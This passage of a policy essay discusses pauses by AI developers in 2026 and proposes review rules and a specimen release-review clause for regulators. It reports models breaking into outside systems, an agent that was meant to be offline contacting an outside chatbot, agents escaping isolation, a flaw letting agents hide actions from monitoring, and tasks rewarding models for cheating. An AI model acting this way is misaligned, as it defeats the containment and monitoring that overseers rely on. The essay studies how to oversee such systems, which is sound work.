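Compensating developers for mistaken orders would give officials a reason to consider the benefits they block, much as Nozick's principle does. But it is hard to decide which orders were mistakes. A two-week hold that ends with a successful test may have been the right decision at the time, even though the developer bore a cost for everyone else's safety. The government could pay the direct costs of such a delay without admitting fault, and pay for lost profits only if a court found the order unlawful. If the money came from the regulator's own budget, the regulator might hesitate to stop a dangerous model, because nobody would pay it for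 the disasters it averted. Paying from the Treasury and publishing the annual total would avoid this problem, but officials would feel less pressure to be careful.

### How developers paused and restarted in 2026

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their own work after their models broke into outside systems. Much of the affected work was reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The table draws on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and press reports of the September pause.

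| Company | What stopped | For how long | Condition for restarting | Who decided that the company had met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | More secure research systems and wider monitoring | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements, and more evidence that its models behaved as intended | OpenAI |
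| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Both had resumed by 31 August | Stronger isolation, live monitoring, and agreed practices for outside testers | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks for most; some were still paused on 31 August | A new monitor, and manual review of some tasks | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | One training run, then all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until 1 October | Confirmation that it had closed the gap, and more attempts to break its defences | OpenAI |

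The companies initially seemed to disagree about whether to pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in mid-August that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. By the end of the month, it had disclosed suspending some of those models' training tasks for weeks. Part of the disagreement was therefore about what counts as a pause. A law requiring a pause would have to specify which activities must stop.

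A company's own approval to resume work is a weak guarantee that its safeguards will function, as OpenAI's experience shows. In August, OpenAI announced that staff should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, having satisfied itself that work could resume. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline contacted an outside chatbot and sent it 18 requests for help with its task. NDTV Profit reports that the automatic shutdown failed and that staff stopped the test by hand two and a half hours after receiving the alert.

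The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the September pause ended on 1 October, when training and internal use of the models resumed. The 11 days in the headline apparently run from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the first training run. It decided on the wider pause later, so that pause may have been shorter. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so outsiders could not question the repairs before training resumed.

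During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape isolation and reach the internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws but kept part of the restriction, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. The models now practise on stored copies of web pages, because OpenAI thinks training with live internet access is not yet responsible. Narrowing a restriction to the activity that caused the problem, as OpenAI did here, is often better than keeping all of it or lifting it entirely.

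There was still no outside check. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers had not verified the repairs. Anthropic planned an independent review by METR, but announced it after restarting most of its work.

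In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults such as rewarding models for cheating. Much like the repair route described above, it required each repaired task to pass a new review before it could be used again. But Anthropic later found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in use. An outsider who rechecked a random sample of the dismissed warnings could have caught this without delaying the other tasks.

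Both companies deserve credit for stopping expensive work without being ordered to and for publishing embarrassing details. But a company that can end its own pause has a strong reason to end it early, especially when it is preparing to sell shares to the public, as Axios reported both companies were. OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing. That would turn one of OpenAI's own conditions into a legal duty, but an outsider would still have to check that the monitoring worked.

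### Rules that take longer than models

To renew an order on fresh evidence, a regulator needs time to collect it. The Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires a US agency to invite public comments and get approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. There are fewer than ten frontier developers, but under the rules, questions to most of an industry are presumed to need clearance anyway. Mark and Scher count up to 208 days for one such clearance. OpenAI's first limited release of Astra came 69 days after that of GPT-5.6. At that pace, OpenAI could release about three more models before a regulator received answers about the newest one.

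Mark and Scher therefore propose exemptions from these procedures. The case for exemptions is strong, but the procedures also protect people. Public comment lets developers, hospitals and rivals point out mistakes before a rule takes effect, such as a definition of training compute that would lead two companies to calculate it differently. An open process also makes it harder to aim a rule at one company, as Lutnick's confidential letter to Anthropic did.

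Slow procedures can also keep restrictions in place. An agency that wants to repeal a rule must usually invite comments again, and in 1983 the US Supreme Court held that agencies must justify a repeal with evidence, as they must a new rule. If Congress exempted only new restrictions from these steps, officials could impose a limit in a day but might need a year to remove it.

Exemptions should be larger where a mistake would do less damage. Requests to a few large developers for test results could skip the clearance altogether, since an unnecessary request wastes only some staff time. A rule that restricts release could take effect immediately in an emergency, but it should expire after six months unless the agency has considered public comments and issued a final version. The agency should be able to relax a rule through the same fast procedure. Permanent rules should go through the full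 process, because nothing forces officials to look at them again.

### A specimen review clause

The clause below applies these ideas to the disputed model. It is written for a case where the regulator has already given the developer a hearing, so the order can last 14 days instead of the seven suggested earlier for an emergency order issued without one. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Duration.** The developer may not release the model or publish its weights for 14 days from the date of this order. Testing may continue. Days on which the developer denies the evaluator access do not count.
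2. **Test.** An evaluator independent of the regulator and the developer will make 200 attempts to reach the controls of ten replica power networks, with alarms, staff and the model's safeguards in place. If equipment fails, the evaluator will repeat the attempt.
3. **Release.** If the model reaches the controls in four attempts or fewer, this order ends at once.
4. **Renewal.** Only a judge may renew this order, after hearing both sides, for up to 14 days at a time and 56 days in total. The regulator must present relevant evidence that it could not reasonably have presented before. The passage of time and continuing uncertainty are not new evidence.
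5. **Partial release.** If the model reaches the controls in 5 to 15 attempts, the developer may give access to vetted security firms during any renewal.
6. **Repair.** The developer may submit a corrected version at any time. The evaluator must repeat the tests that the correction could affect within seven days.
7. **Reasons.** Within two days of issuing, renewing or ending this order, the regulator must publish its reasons, the test results and the milder measures it considered. It may withhold details that would help an attacker.

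The limit of four successes makes a mistaken release unlikely. A model with a true success rate of 5% would pass only about 3% of the time, while one with a rate of 1% would pass about 95% of the time. A model with a 3% rate might be safe enough but would usually fail, so the clause treats 5 to 15 successes as inconclusive. With 16 or more, the true rate is probably above 5%, and the regulator would have good grounds for renewal and could use the 56 days to seek a longer restriction through the ordinary procedure.

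Suppose the regulator issues the order 14 days before the planned release. The evaluator can make two attempts a day on each replica, so it needs ten days. If the model passes, the developer can release it on schedule and loses almost nothing. If the original result was accurate and the new safeguards and alarms make no difference, the model will succeed about 60 times, and the regulator can take that result to a judge before the order expires.

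This timetable works only if the ten replicas already exist. If the regulator has to build them first, the 14 days could end with no result. A judge could then renew the restriction once, but only on proof that the evaluator has begun and needs a fixed number of extra days. After that, the developer could offer the model on its own servers under close monitoring, while a separate order barred it from publishing the weights until the test was finished. The government would bear part of the risk of its own delay, but would not have to allow publication of the weights, which nobody could reverse.
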